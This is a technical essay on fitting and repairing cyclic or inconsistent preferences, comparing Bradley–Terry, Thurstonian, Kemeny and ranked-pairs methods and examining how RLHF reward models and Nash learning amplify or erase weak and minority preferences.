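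Rejecting the null is also not evidence for a mixture. The test found significant violations in all nine of the fits that have one component or very nearly one, and the mixture model did not capture what caused them. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the excess shortfall was 7.7 percentage points, among the largest in the study, yet the fitted mixture had a single component.

The prediction results are better evidence, since they test the mixture on unseen pairs. But the comparison was only with single Bradley–Terry utilities, with and without coin flips. A model with a cyclic term, or with a separate variance for each option, might have predicted just as well. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture from correlated noise and have no independent evidence for the components.

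Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model might act as a "parliament of thoughts", because its training data come from millions of authors with incompatible values. But conflicting values are unlikely to explain disagreement about the population of Denver. In the fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B, two components with weights of 29% and 12% rank Denver third, while the component with the largest weight ranks it 41st. They call this "structured confusion" and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral task. However, the fitting method produces several components in both cases, so a researcher cannot use the number of components to tell confusion from plural values.

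One uncertain item could be enough to produce such a result. Suppose a model always ranks 49 cities correctly by size, but puts a fiftieth, Denver, above all of them in 41% of trials and below all of them in 59%. Given any two of the 49, it always picks the larger over the smaller, and it picks either one over Denver 59% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require it to pick the larger city over Denver every time, so the shortfall is 41 percentage points. A mixture could describe this model with two components that differ only in where they place Denver, for an effective number of 1.97 components. A simpler description is a single ordering with uncertainty about Denver's size.

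### Repair when there are several orderings

The methods in earlier sections repair a cycle by treating some of the agent's choices as mistakes. If the agent switches between consistent orderings, it may have made no mistakes. Repair would then mean choosing one ordering or giving one more weight. Giving one of the three cyclic orderings more than half the weight removes the majority cycle, but the agent will still contradict itself from one trial to the next until it uses only one ordering.

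The fitted weights estimate how often the agent uses each ordering, but they don't determine which one a repair should keep. The agent might reject its most common ordering on reflection, or it may have good reason to keep them all. For example, making the advisor follow one of her three orderings every day would only make her walk more, and her choices are consistent once the options include the day.

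The question about Denver, by contrast, has a right answer. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the US, so DeepSeek-R1 14B would be wrong to adopt either the ordering that puts Denver third or the one that puts it 41st. Repair here means correcting an error, and the correction has to come from census figures because none of the model's orderings ranks Denver correctly.

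## Checking what each method does to weak and noisy preferences

Each method so far can lose some kind of weak preference. A Bradley–Terry fit can overturn a weak preference even when the agent's choices contain no cycle. Kemeny's rule never does that, but it can overturn one strong preference to keep several weak ones. A small term in a utility function is usually undetectable in any single pair, and a model can estimate it only by combining many pairs.

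| Method | Near-even preference | Small term | Noisy preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, or Thurstonian with equal variances | Overturned if total wins point the other way | Kept within the scores, but too small to detect in one pair | Flattened |
| Thurstonian with a variance for each option | Can be kept by making one variance very large | As above | Kept as a large variance, if the noise belongs to one option |
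| Kemeny | Kept if there is no cycle; several together can overturn a strong preference | Treated as a near-even preference | Reduced to the direction of the majority |
| Ranked pairs | Kept unless stronger preferences imply the opposite | Treated as a near-even preference | Reduced to the direction of the majority |
| Bradley–Terry with a coefficient for a feature | As for Bradley–Terry | Kept, given enough pairs | Kept separate if the feature causes the noise |
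| Bradley–Terry with a lasso penalty | Flattened, sometimes to a tie | Removed from a single pair, nearly all kept in pooled data | Flattened further |

### A near-even preference with no cycle

An earlier example showed that a Bradley–Terry fit can reorder majority choices that contain no cycle. To see how far the fit can depart from the data, suppose an agent picks A over B in 51% of trials, A over C in 51% and B over C in 99%. Kemeny's rule, Slater's rule and ranked pairs all rank them A, B, C, as the majority choices do, because Aazami and Bray prove that all p-orderings agree when there is no cycle.

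With 100 trials per pair, B wins 148 times, A 102 and C 50, so Bradley–Terry ranks B first. The fitted probabilities are 0.33 for A over B, 0.81 for B over C and 0.69 for A over C. The fit reverses the near-even preference for A over B and makes the near-even preference for A over C much stronger.

Ranking options by total wins is known as the Borda count. It comes from elections, where a candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define an option's Borda count as the average probability that the agent prefers it to the other options. They prove that when every pair has the same number of trials, Bradley–Terry scores follow this order, even if the fit penalizes squared scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) gives another proof for fits without a penalty.

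If A and B had equal utility, the model would predict that the agent picks each over C about 75% of the time, but the agent picks B over C in 99% of trials and A over C in 51%. The total divergence from the data would be 0.38. Giving B a higher utility than A lowers the divergence to 0.30, because the model can then predict a higher rate for B over C and a lower rate for A over C.

Consider three options where each pair has the same number of trials and majority choices rank them A, B, C. Counting wins shows that the fit puts B above A whenever the margin of B over C exceeds the margin of A over C plus twice the margin of A over B. Here the margin of B over C is 0.98 and the other two margins are 0.02 each, so the condition holds, with 0.98 well above 0.06.

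Jiang and colleagues report a theorem by Saari and Merlin that limits how far the two orderings can differ. The Borda count always ranks Kemeny's first option above Kemeny's last, and Kemeny's rule always ranks the Borda count's first option above the Borda count's last. With three options, the Bradley–Terry fit can therefore disagree with Kemeny's rule only about the order of the middle option and one of its neighbors. With more options, the two orderings can differ in any way that respects those two constraints.

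Kemeny's rule gives the correct ranking for the true percentages, but that ranking is hard to recover from data. Telling 51% from 50% takes about 19,600 trials. With 100 trials per pair, Kemeny's rule puts A first in only about half of experiments, while Bradley–Terry puts B first in nearly all of them. A researcher who repeats the experiment might find Bradley–Terry more reassuring, although it reliably reverses the agent's majority choice.

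A Thurstonian model with equal variances also gives about 0.33 for A over B. Letting each option have its own variance changes the result, as these values show:

| Option | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 100 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 |

The model now predicts A over B in 50.8% of trials, A over C in 51.2% and B over C in 99%. A has the highest mean utility, but its utility varies so much that B and C are each chosen over it almost half the time. Increasing A's standard deviation and adjusting its mean to match brings the predictions as close to the data as we like. So no finite standard deviation fits best, and the fitted value depends on where the software stops.

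### Which properties likelihood fits satisfy

In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) ask whether maximum-likelihood scores meet four conditions from economics and voting theory. They study models in which the choice probability is a fixed increasing function of the difference between two scores. These include Bradley–Terry and the equal-variance Thurstonian model, but not the model with a separate variance for each option.

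Likelihood fits satisfy a version of Pareto efficiency. If an agent picks A over B more often than the reverse, and A has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other option, then A's score must be at least as high as B's. If B's score were higher, swapping the two scores would make the data more probable. This guarantee does not apply to A in the 51% example, because B has a much better record than A against C.

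A simpler condition would be that if an agent always picks A over B, the fit must not put B above A. Noothigattu and colleagues explain why this is too strict. If an agent picks A over B 100 times, B over C once and C over A once, with no choices the other way, the condition would force all three scores to be equal, although the evidence for A over B is far stronger than the rest.

Under mild mathematical conditions, likelihood fits also satisfy monotonicity: adding another choice of A over B never lowers A's score relative to any other option, and never raises B's. But one extra choice can move every score. In one simulated example with four options, extra choices between two of them reversed the order of the other two. The fit can therefore reverse a near-even preference without any new evidence about that pair.

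The third condition is pairwise majority consistency, which requires the scores to follow the majority choices whenever those form an ordering. Likelihood fits fail it, and monotonicity helps explain why. In Noothigattu and colleagues' example, an agent picks A over B in three of five trials, A over C in three of five, and B over C in ten of eleven. With only one choice of B over C and one of C over B, the fit would put A first and tie B and C. Each further choice of B over C raises B's score and lowers C's, and B passes A at about the fourth choice of B over C. Because the fit responds this way to every strong preference, it will sometimes override a weak one elsewhere.

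To measure how often this happens, Noothigattu and colleagues sampled three-option data sets uniformly from those whose majority choices form an ordering. Bradley–Terry failed to reproduce that ordering in 16.6% of them, and the equal-variance Thurstonian model failed in 17.8%. For Bradley–Terry with equal trials, the rule about margins gives a failure rate of exactly one in six. The fit reverses the top two options in half of these cases and the bottom two in the other half. Real choices needn't be spread uniformly, so the rate for a particular agent could be much higher or lower.

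The last condition, separability, says that if A ranks above C in the separate fits to two data sets, it should also rank above C in the fit to the combined data. Suppose that under one wording an agent picks A over C in six of ten trials and C over B in 100 of 101. Under another wording it again picks A over C in six of ten, but picks B over A in 100 of 101. Each separate fit puts A above C. The combined fit gives C, B, A, because the preference for A over C now conflicts with two far stronger ones. Kemeny's rule also puts C above A in the combined data.

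When every pair of options has the same number of trials, Bradley–Terry can't fail separability, because an option with more wins in both data sets also has more wins in total. The equal-variance Thurstonian model still fails on about 1.5% of pairs of three-option data sets. Balancing the trials is therefore an easy precaution for anyone who pools data from different wordings.

Noothigattu and colleagues do not consider these failures defects. They consider Pareto efficiency and monotonicity more important, and point out that the model respects strong preferences at the expense of weak majorities. This position is reasonable for combining many people's opinions, but much less convincing for preference repair. If an agent's majority choices already form an ordering, there is no majority cycle to remove, so a method that changes the ordering is doing something other than repair.

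### Several weak preferences against a strong one

Now suppose an agent picks X over Y in 90% of trials, a margin of 0.8. It also picks Y over each of three other options, Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃, in 65% of trials, and picks each of them over X in 65% of trials, so these six margins are all 0.3. It has no preference among the three Zs.

Each Z forms a cycle with X and Y. An ordering that keeps X above Y must overturn at least one choice for every Z, for a total penalty of 0.9. An ordering that puts Y first, the Zs next and X last overturns only the choice of X over Y, for a penalty of 0.8. Kemeny's rule therefore ranks Y first and X last, even though the agent chooses X over Y nine times out of ten.

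Bradley–Terry gives the same ordering. In 100 trials per pair, Y wins 205 times, each Z wins 200 times and X wins 195 times. The fitted probability of choosing X over Y is 0.48, and every other fitted probability is within 0.02 of 0.5, so the model describes an agent with almost no preferences.

With only two Zs, both methods would keep X above Y. In effect, they both compare 0.8 with 0.3 times the number of Zs, so adding a third Z reverses the ranking. If the Zs are near-copies of a single option, whether the agent is said to prefer X to Y depends on how many copies the researcher chose to include. If they are quite different options, there is a stronger case for letting three separate conflicts count against the strong preference.

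Ranked pairs accepts X over Y first and never reverses it. Squaring the margins also keeps X over Y, because the penalty for reversing it is then 0.64, while the penalty for keeping it is 3 × 0.09, or 0.27. In the family of p-orderings, X over Y is kept once p exceeds about 1.12, just above Kemeny's value of 1. With squared margins, eight Zs would still reverse X over Y, whereas under ranked pairs no number of them could.

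The choice between margins and squared margins partly depends on whether the agent makes errors at the same rate on every pair, as the statistical argument for Kemeny's rule assumes. If each pair has its own error rate, overturning the preference for X over Y lowers the log-likelihood by 0.37 for each trial of that pair. Overturning three of the weaker preferences lowers it by only 0.14, which favors keeping X over Y. A shared error rate is hard to defend here because the agent's choice probabilities range from 50% to 90%.

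Keeping the strong preference leaves the rest of the ranking undecided. Under squared margins, each Z can go either above X or below Y with the same penalty, so 24 orderings are optimal, and they agree only that X comes directly above Y. Kemeny's rule has six optimal orderings, which differ only in how they arrange the Zs. Raising p further would not break the tie among the 24, because the 0.3 margins stay equal.

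A Thurstonian model with separate variances can also keep the preference for X over Y at 90%. It gives X and Y small variances and the Zs very large ones, which brings every choice between a Z and X or Y to about 50%. Its total divergence from the data is 0.27, compared with 0.64 for Bradley–Terry.

Kemeny's result depends on a difference of 0.1, but with 20 trials per pair, the standard error of a single 0.3 margin is about 0.21. Two careful researchers could easily get opposite answers about X and Y from sampling error alone.

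### A small term spread over many pairs

An agent might slightly prefer goods in recyclable packaging, with the packaging adding 0.08 to the log-odds of choosing any good. If two goods were otherwise equally attractive, the agent would pick the one in recyclable packaging 52% of the time. Detecting that preference in a single pair would take about 4,900 trials, according to the earlier calculation.

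A researcher could spread the same number of trials over 245 pairs, with 20 trials for each pair. In any one pair, the recyclable option has about a 48% chance of winning a majority and a 34% chance of losing, and otherwise it ties. Looking at the pairs one by one would suggest that packaging helps some goods and hurts others. But across all 4,900 trials, the agent is expected to choose the recyclable option 2,548 times, which is 98 more than half. That difference is 2.8 times the standard error of 35, so the effect is clear when the trials are pooled.

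The goods don't have to be equally attractive. We can add the packaging to the Bradley–Terry model by writing the log-odds of i over j as

uᵢ − uⱼ + β(xᵢ − xⱼ),

where xᵢ is 1 if good i comes in recyclable packaging and 0 if it doesn't. The scores account for the goods themselves, and every pair in which only one package is recyclable contributes to the single coefficient β. If the differences between goods have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds and the scores are already known, estimating β equally well takes about 5,900 trials. The increase is modest because lopsided pairs carry less information.

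This works only if the same good appears in both kinds of packaging. If a good's packaging never changes, adding 0.08 to its score has the same effect as adding 0.08 for the packaging. Okahara and colleagues make this point about models whose features belong to individual options. In their own model, features belong to pairs, and each has its own coefficient. They also warn that cyclic choices can bias the estimated effects of features in an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, which is one reason they include a cyclic term.

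Replacing each choice probability with the majority choice discards most of the information these data contain about the small term. With the same spread of differences between goods, recyclable packaging reverses the majority choice in only about 3% of the pairs where one good has it and the other doesn't, so it appears decisive in those pairs and irrelevant in the rest. A stricter threshold removes the term almost completely. Suppose a researcher runs 20 trials per pair and treats a pair as even unless a 5% test rejects equality. Among goods that differ only in recyclable packaging, the researcher would then classify about 96% of pairs as even.

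Some models can create such ties themselves. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces the logistic curve with one that can have flat stretches, so it can predict exactly 50% for two options with different scores. This is sensible when there are too few trials to separate them. The paper recommends ranking options by their fitted Borda counts instead of their scores, so two options that tie against each other can still rank differently based on their results against the other options.

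Penalties shrink the estimate from a single pair much more than the estimate from pooled data. The lasso penalty that merged B and C in the running example (7.5 units of log-likelihood per unit of score) reduces the gap to zero for one pair with 100 trials and a 52% preference. The same penalty on β in the pooled data lowers the estimate only from 0.08 to 0.074. A ridge penalty strong enough to halve the gap in the single pair would leave the pooled estimate at 0.078.

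When the same small term affects many pairs, Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs treat it as many separate margins of 0.04. Under ranked pairs, no number of these margins can outweigh a stronger preference. Under Kemeny's rule, 21 of them can outweigh a margin of 0.8, in the same way as the three Zs did. With squared margins, it would take more than 400.

When a model scores options only by their features, pooling can also reverse a weak preference that all voters share. In a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), one group of voters gives two features weights of 1 and 1, and the other gives them weights of −1 and 0. If one option has 0.01 less of the first feature than another option and 0.02 more of the second, both groups prefer it by 0.01. But a single pair of pooled weights will rank it higher only if the second weight is more than half the first (assuming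 the first is positive), and that may depend mostly on choices between other options. The Pareto guarantee of Noothigattu and colleagues does not help here because it relies on swapping the scores of two options, which is impossible when their features determine those scores.

### Preferences that change with the context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data. It could be the day of the week, the agent's goal or a random error in judging an option.

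The earlier agent picked C over A in 95% of trials when C was listed first and in 15% when A was listed first, for a pooled rate of 55%. A Bradley–Terry model can correct for this by including a coefficient for being listed first. The log-odds of C over A are 2.94 in one order and −1.73 in the other, and their average, 0.60, is the preference with the position effect removed. That corresponds to choosing C about 65% of the time, compared with the pooled 55%. Estimating one coefficient from all pairs works only if the position effect is similar for every pair. If order matters only for A and C, a shared coefficient will understate the effect for that pair and wrongly adjust the others.

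Noise is least harmful when it affects every option in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry ranks options by their average utility if the noise in each option's utility is independent and has the same distribution, and that distribution meets a mild condition. The noise moves the choice probabilities closer to 50% but doesn't change the order of the options.

The fitted order of options can be badly wrong when only some options are noisy. In one simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each option is a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 have a utility equal to their number. The rest are worth either twice their number or nothing, depending on an unrecorded coin flip, so their average utility also equals their number. An option of 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than one of 0.5, but the agent picks it over 0.5 only half the time. The 0.9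 option has the same Borda count as an option of 0.4. They found that ordinary Bradley–Terry scores closely matched the Borda count, while a Thurstonian model with a variance for each option correctly identified the options above 0.8 as the noisy ones.

Knowing which options are noisy is not enough to recover their average utility. The choice rates of 51%, 51% and 99% could come from an agent that likes A best in 51% of contexts and least in the other 49%, and almost always prefers B to C. Suppose B is usually worth 0.1 and C is worth 0. If A is worth 10 in the good contexts and −10 in the bad ones, its average is 0.2 and it belongs first. If A is worth −11 in the bad contexts instead, its average is about −0.3 and it belongs last, yet the agent makes the same choices. The Thurstonian fit puts A first in both cases, because under that model the option picked more often has the higher mean.

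No fitting method that uses only pairwise choices can solve this problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every such method ranks some agent's average utilities wrongly, even with unlimited data. Ratings could help, because they can record how much better or worse A is in each context. A least-squares fit to accurate utility ratings recovers the averages.

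## When the fit is part of training: reward models

Companies that train language models often fit a utility function to people's choices between answers, then train the model to write answers that score well on it. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the fitted utility function is called the reward model. Fitting the reward model removes any cycles in people's choices before the language model's training on it begins. That training can then turn a 55% preference between two answers into a nearly absolute one. The reward model ranks the answers to each question consistently, but the language model's own choices may still be inconsistent.

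### From comparisons to rewards

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers. The result is the reference model.
2. The reference model writes pairs of answers to prompts, and annotators pick the better answer in each pair. Developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to these choices by maximum likelihood.
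3. Developers train the language model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The reward model is a neural network, so it can also score answers that no annotator has seen. It gives each answer to a prompt a single number, so its preferences among them can't form a cycle. Suppose A, B and C are three answers to one prompt, and annotators choose between them at the rates in the running example. If the network is flexible enough to fit the three scores freely, the rewards are 0.84 for A, 0.21 for B and 0 for C. These numbers don't show that annotators picked C over A 55% of the time.

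The cycle might not appear in the data either. If annotators compare only one pair of answers for each prompt, no prompt has the three comparisons needed to show a cycle.

### How training amplifies a small gap

The third step maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). For any two answers, this means

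policy odds = reference odds × exp(reward gap / β),

where the policy is the trained model's distribution over answers.

If annotators pick one answer over another in 55% of comparisons, and the reward model has no other answers to fit, the gap between the two answers' rewards is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The table shows how often the trained model gives the favored answer instead of the other one.

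| Reference model gives the favored answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% of the time | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% of the time | 1.2% | 7% | 36% |

In the first row, a β of 1 reproduces the annotators' preference exactly. A β of 0.1 raises their odds to the tenth power, which turns 1.22 to 1 into 7.4 to 1. The reward model represents the near-even preference accurately, so the exaggeration comes entirely from the third step. Xiao and colleagues point out that without any penalty, the best policy always gives the answer with the higher reward, even if only 51% of annotators prefer it.

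With all three answers from the running example, training amplifies a preference that the annotators didn't have. They chose C over A 55% of the time, but the fit predicts that they would choose A over C 70% of the time. If the reference model gives each answer equal probability and β is 0.1, training makes A about 4,300 times as likely as C, and the trained model answers A 99.8% of the time.

A β below 1 can also correct a reward model whose gaps are too small, but here no single value corrects every pair. The fit has flattened the 90% preference for A over B to 65%, and a β of 0.29 would restore it to 90%. The same β would put A over C at 95% and B over C at 68%, although annotators chose B over C 80% of the time.

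These figures describe the best solution to the training problem, which real training may not reach. Stopping early keeps the model closer to the reference model but doesn't change the best solution.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases where the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. A small β can cause this, but they consider the reference model a more important cause. If the reference model almost never gives one of two answers, the trained model will rarely give that answer either, unless the reward gap in that answer's favor is large compared with β. This happens even if the reward model represents the annotators perfectly.

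Xiao and colleagues tested two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. The reference model usually gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that length may explain this, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of one half, a 20-token answer is 1,024 times less likely than a 10-token answer. To make the two equally likely after training, annotators would have to prefer the longer one by 1,024 to 1 at a β of 1, but only by 2 to 1 at a β of 0.1. Lowering β therefore reduces the reference model's influence, but it also exaggerates the annotators' majority.

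The experiment shows that individual texts have very unequal probabilities, which is weaker evidence about opinions. Thousands of texts might recommend tea, and thousands of others coffee. A model could recommend each drink half the time even if any particular pair of texts had very unequal probabilities.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, preference matching, replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied answers. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward), which is the same as using a β of 1 and a reference model that gives every answer equal probability. Applied directly, preference matching also gives too much probability to nonsense, because most strings of tokens are meaningless. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is, rose from about 7 to more than 2,300. A revised version keeps the original penalty for answers to which the reference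 model gives very low probability. It lowered the average divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

Perfect preference matching reproduces the preferences encoded in the reward model, which may differ from those of the annotators. In the running example, it would make A more common than C by 70 to 30, although annotators slightly preferred C. No distribution over answers could reproduce the cycle, for the same reason that no utility function can.

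### Combining annotators who disagree

Annotators often disagree. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two projects with trained annotators. The reward model isn't told who made each choice, so the annotator's identity is part of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context.

Disagreement between annotators can produce a cycle even if each annotator is consistent, as when three equally large groups each hold one of the first advisor's three orderings. All three answers then get equal rewards, so training leaves the reference model's odds between them unchanged, as it would if the annotators had no preferences instead of strong, conflicting ones.

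Siththaranjan and colleagues show that disagreement can harm a minority even when there is no cycle. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on college applications, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, while low-income users badly need that information. Suppose including it lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. Average utility then rises by 1.2 units. But the reward model reflects only the 4-to-1 majority against including the information, and a β of 0.1 turns those odds into about a million to one.

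Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry ranks options by Borda count, which doesn't account for how much each annotator gains or loses. They caution that giving extreme preferences more weight could also be dangerous.

Borda counts also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose three annotators rank the answers B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C, and each compares every pair once. B wins eight comparisons and A wins seven, so B gets the highest reward. If the two who prefer A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls to six and A gets the highest reward.

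In a test with real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a set of comparisons in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each part and a third on both. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the helpfulness model scored a harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the harmlessness model and 25% for the combined model. When judging which of two harmless answers was more helpful, the combined model was right 68% of the time and the harmlessness model about 50%, which is what guessing would give.

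Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models that estimate a distribution of rewards for each answer, and judged each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution. This penalizes answers that one objective favors and the other opposes. The best version preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time and was 66% accurate on helpfulness. These figures measure the reward models' preferences, from which they infer how a chatbot trained on those rewards would behave.

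### Reversing a preference that everyone shares

In the simulation from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a single set of feature weights could reverse a preference that every voter shared. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that Bradley–Terry and a broad class of other fitting methods can fail this way when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features.

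The proof uses the same two groups, with feature weights of (1, 1) and (−1, 0), and three answers with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). If 60% of annotators belong to the first group, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the first feature a weight of 0.27 and the second a weight of zero. The proof then adds a near-copy of each answer. The copies differ so little from their originals that the fitted weights hardly change. The copy of the third answer has features (−0.01, 0.02), so every annotator prefers it to the original, but the reward model ranks it below the original because it has less of the first feature.

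In this example the reversal would do little damage. The reward gap is only about 0.003, so even a β of 0.1 changes the odds between the two answers by about 3%. Developers also usually train the features along with the weights. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and offer them as a way to compare methods.

Changing the fitting method doesn't easily solve the problem. If the majority choices form an ordering that some set of weights can produce, fitting only the direction of each majority preserves that ordering. But Ge and colleagues prove that any rule using only majority directions will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. Kemeny's rule can also do this when it is limited to orderings that some set of weights can produce.

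Ge and colleagues propose a rule that first excludes every ordering that reverses a unanimous preference. From the answers ranked first in at least one remaining ordering, it picks the one that beats the most other answers by majority, then fills the next places the same way. The rule avoids both failures and handles cycles, but it returns only an ordering. Developers would still have to choose the size of the reward gaps, which, divided by β, determine how strongly training favors each answer.

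Later work has moved closer to practical training. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for linear reward models that violates the two conditions less often than Bradley–Terry and accepts incomplete and cyclic preferences. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal to reweight the Bradley–Terry fit so that it satisfies a condition on near-copies. Such a condition addresses problems like the one in the earlier example, where adding a third, similar option reversed a 90% preference.

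### Reward models that can represent cycles

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, build on an earlier alternative called the General Preference Model. It gives each answer a vector instead of a single score and calculates the log-odds of i over j as

vᵢᵀ W vⱼ,

where W is a matrix chosen so that swapping the answers reverses the sign. In two dimensions we can picture the answers as points on a circle, with log-odds proportional to the sine of the angle from i to j. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, each beats the next. Setting the constant of proportionality to 1.6 gives the equal cycle in which every choice has a probability of 80%.

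No fourth answer on this circle can beat all three. All three would have to lie within the half-circle ahead of it, and three points 120 degrees apart don't fit in a half-circle. Huang and colleagues prove that adding dimensions helps, but that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is still some cycle for which no answer can beat every member.

They solve this by giving each answer an ordinary reward in addition to the cyclic term. The result has the same structure as HodgeRank, with scores and a cyclic remainder. A high enough reward makes the fourth answer beat A, B and C without changing the cycle among them.

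In an artificial test with three answers whose preferences form a cycle and a fourth that beats them all, the combined model learned faster than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and ended up more accurate. The two-dimensional version failed to learn the cycle.

The gains on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly asks a reward model to pick the best of four answers, were small:

| Average accuracy | Reward model based on Gemma-2B | Reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B |
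|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, best version | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Combined model, best version | 57.6% | 71.0% |

Huang and colleagues highlight the improvement on questions with several equally good answers. On the larger model, however, the score rose from 73.53% to 74.51%, which looks like a difference of one question because scores move in steps of 1/102. Removing a component from one version of the combined model raised its average by 0.6 points, which is most of its advantage over Bradley–Terry. The benchmark tests whether a model can separate good answers from bad ones, which doesn't require it to represent cycles.

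The size of the cyclic part also doesn't show how cyclic people's preferences are. The theory requires the vectors to average zero, so that all consistent preferences go into the reward. In one trained model, the vectors averaged about (0.13, −0.51), and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may contain some of the consistent ranking.

### Nash learning

A preference model that represents cycles gives no single reward to maximize, so training needs a different objective. One approach is to maximize how often the trained model's answers beat those of a fixed opponent. But this gives each answer a single score, its win rate against that opponent, so the cycles are lost again.

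Nash learning, which Munos and colleagues introduced, lets the opponent adapt. Two language models answer the same prompt, and the preference model gives the probability that annotators would prefer the first answer. The aim is a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In the running example, no single answer achieves this, because for each answer there is another that annotators prefer. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the solution is to answer C 53% of the time, A 40% and B 7%.

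C is therefore the most common answer, although Bradley–Terry and Kemeny both rank it last. Only B beats C, and the policy seldom answers B because A beats B so heavily. The result also depends on the weakest preference, C over A. If annotators picked C 49% of the time instead of 55%, A would beat both other answers and the policy would always answer A.

Nash learning follows majority choices that Bradley–Terry can reverse. In the earlier example with choice probabilities of 51%, 51% and 99%, Nash learning selects A, which narrowly beats both alternatives, while Bradley–Terry ranks B first. But Nash learning doesn't preserve the strength of a near-even preference. If one of two answers is preferred 55% of the time, the policy always gives that answer unless a penalty keeps the policy near the reference model.

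Huang and colleagues approach the Nash solution gradually, giving extra weight to the ordinary reward at first and phasing in the cyclic part. Over three rounds of training, the ordinary reward has weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58, and the cyclic part has weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42. After those rounds, their policy with the smaller reward model had a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with responses judged by a GPT model, compared with 40.9% for a similar method using Bradley–Terry. The improvement is weak evidence that representing cycles helps, because most of the training signal came from the ordinary reward.

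### The trained model's own choices

A Bradley–Terry reward model is consistent only among answers to the same prompt. The questions "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" are three different prompts to a language model, so the reward model scores the answers to each one separately.

Suppose annotators judge the answers to these three questions at the rates in the running example. Each question has only two possible answers, so the reward model can match all three rates exactly, with reward gaps of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.20. If the reference model picks both answers equally often, training with a β of 0.1 produces a model that practically always picks A over B and B over C, and picks C over A 88% of the time. The trained model's cycle is much stronger than the annotators', although the reward model is transitive within every prompt.

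In practice, the reward model uses the same network for every prompt, which may make its scores for related questions more consistent. But the fitting method doesn't require this consistency, and annotators may never have judged questions about the outcomes a researcher later asks about. Andrews observes that RLHF and the alternative from Ge and colleagues both generate reward signals but don't enforce coherence on the model's outputs. Both methods repair the annotators' recorded preferences, so a researcher still has to test whether the trained model's choices are consistent.

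## Testing whether one utility describes larger language models better

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models had fewer cycles in their choices, and that a single fitted utility predicted those choices better. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in cycles among models that had to do the tasks they chose. Neither result shows that larger models have repaired their preferences. A model that chooses more decisively will show fewer cycles even if its ordering stays the same, and a utility that fits one set of choices well can still predict the model's other behavior poorly.

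### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking Earth. They showed two outcomes at a time to 18 open-weight and five proprietary models, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, a setting that leaves the model's answer probabilities unchanged. They measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

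Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to test on every language model, so the researchers chose pairs adaptively. They began with a random set in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a Thurstonian model with a separate mean and variance for each outcome. They then added pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, refitted the model, and repeated. With the same number of questions, this method predicted choices more accurately than random selection.

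Their procedure's optional last step fills in untested pairs with the fitted model's confident predictions. These predictions agree with the fitted utility by construction, so anyone who uses this step has to leave them out when counting cycles or measuring the fit.

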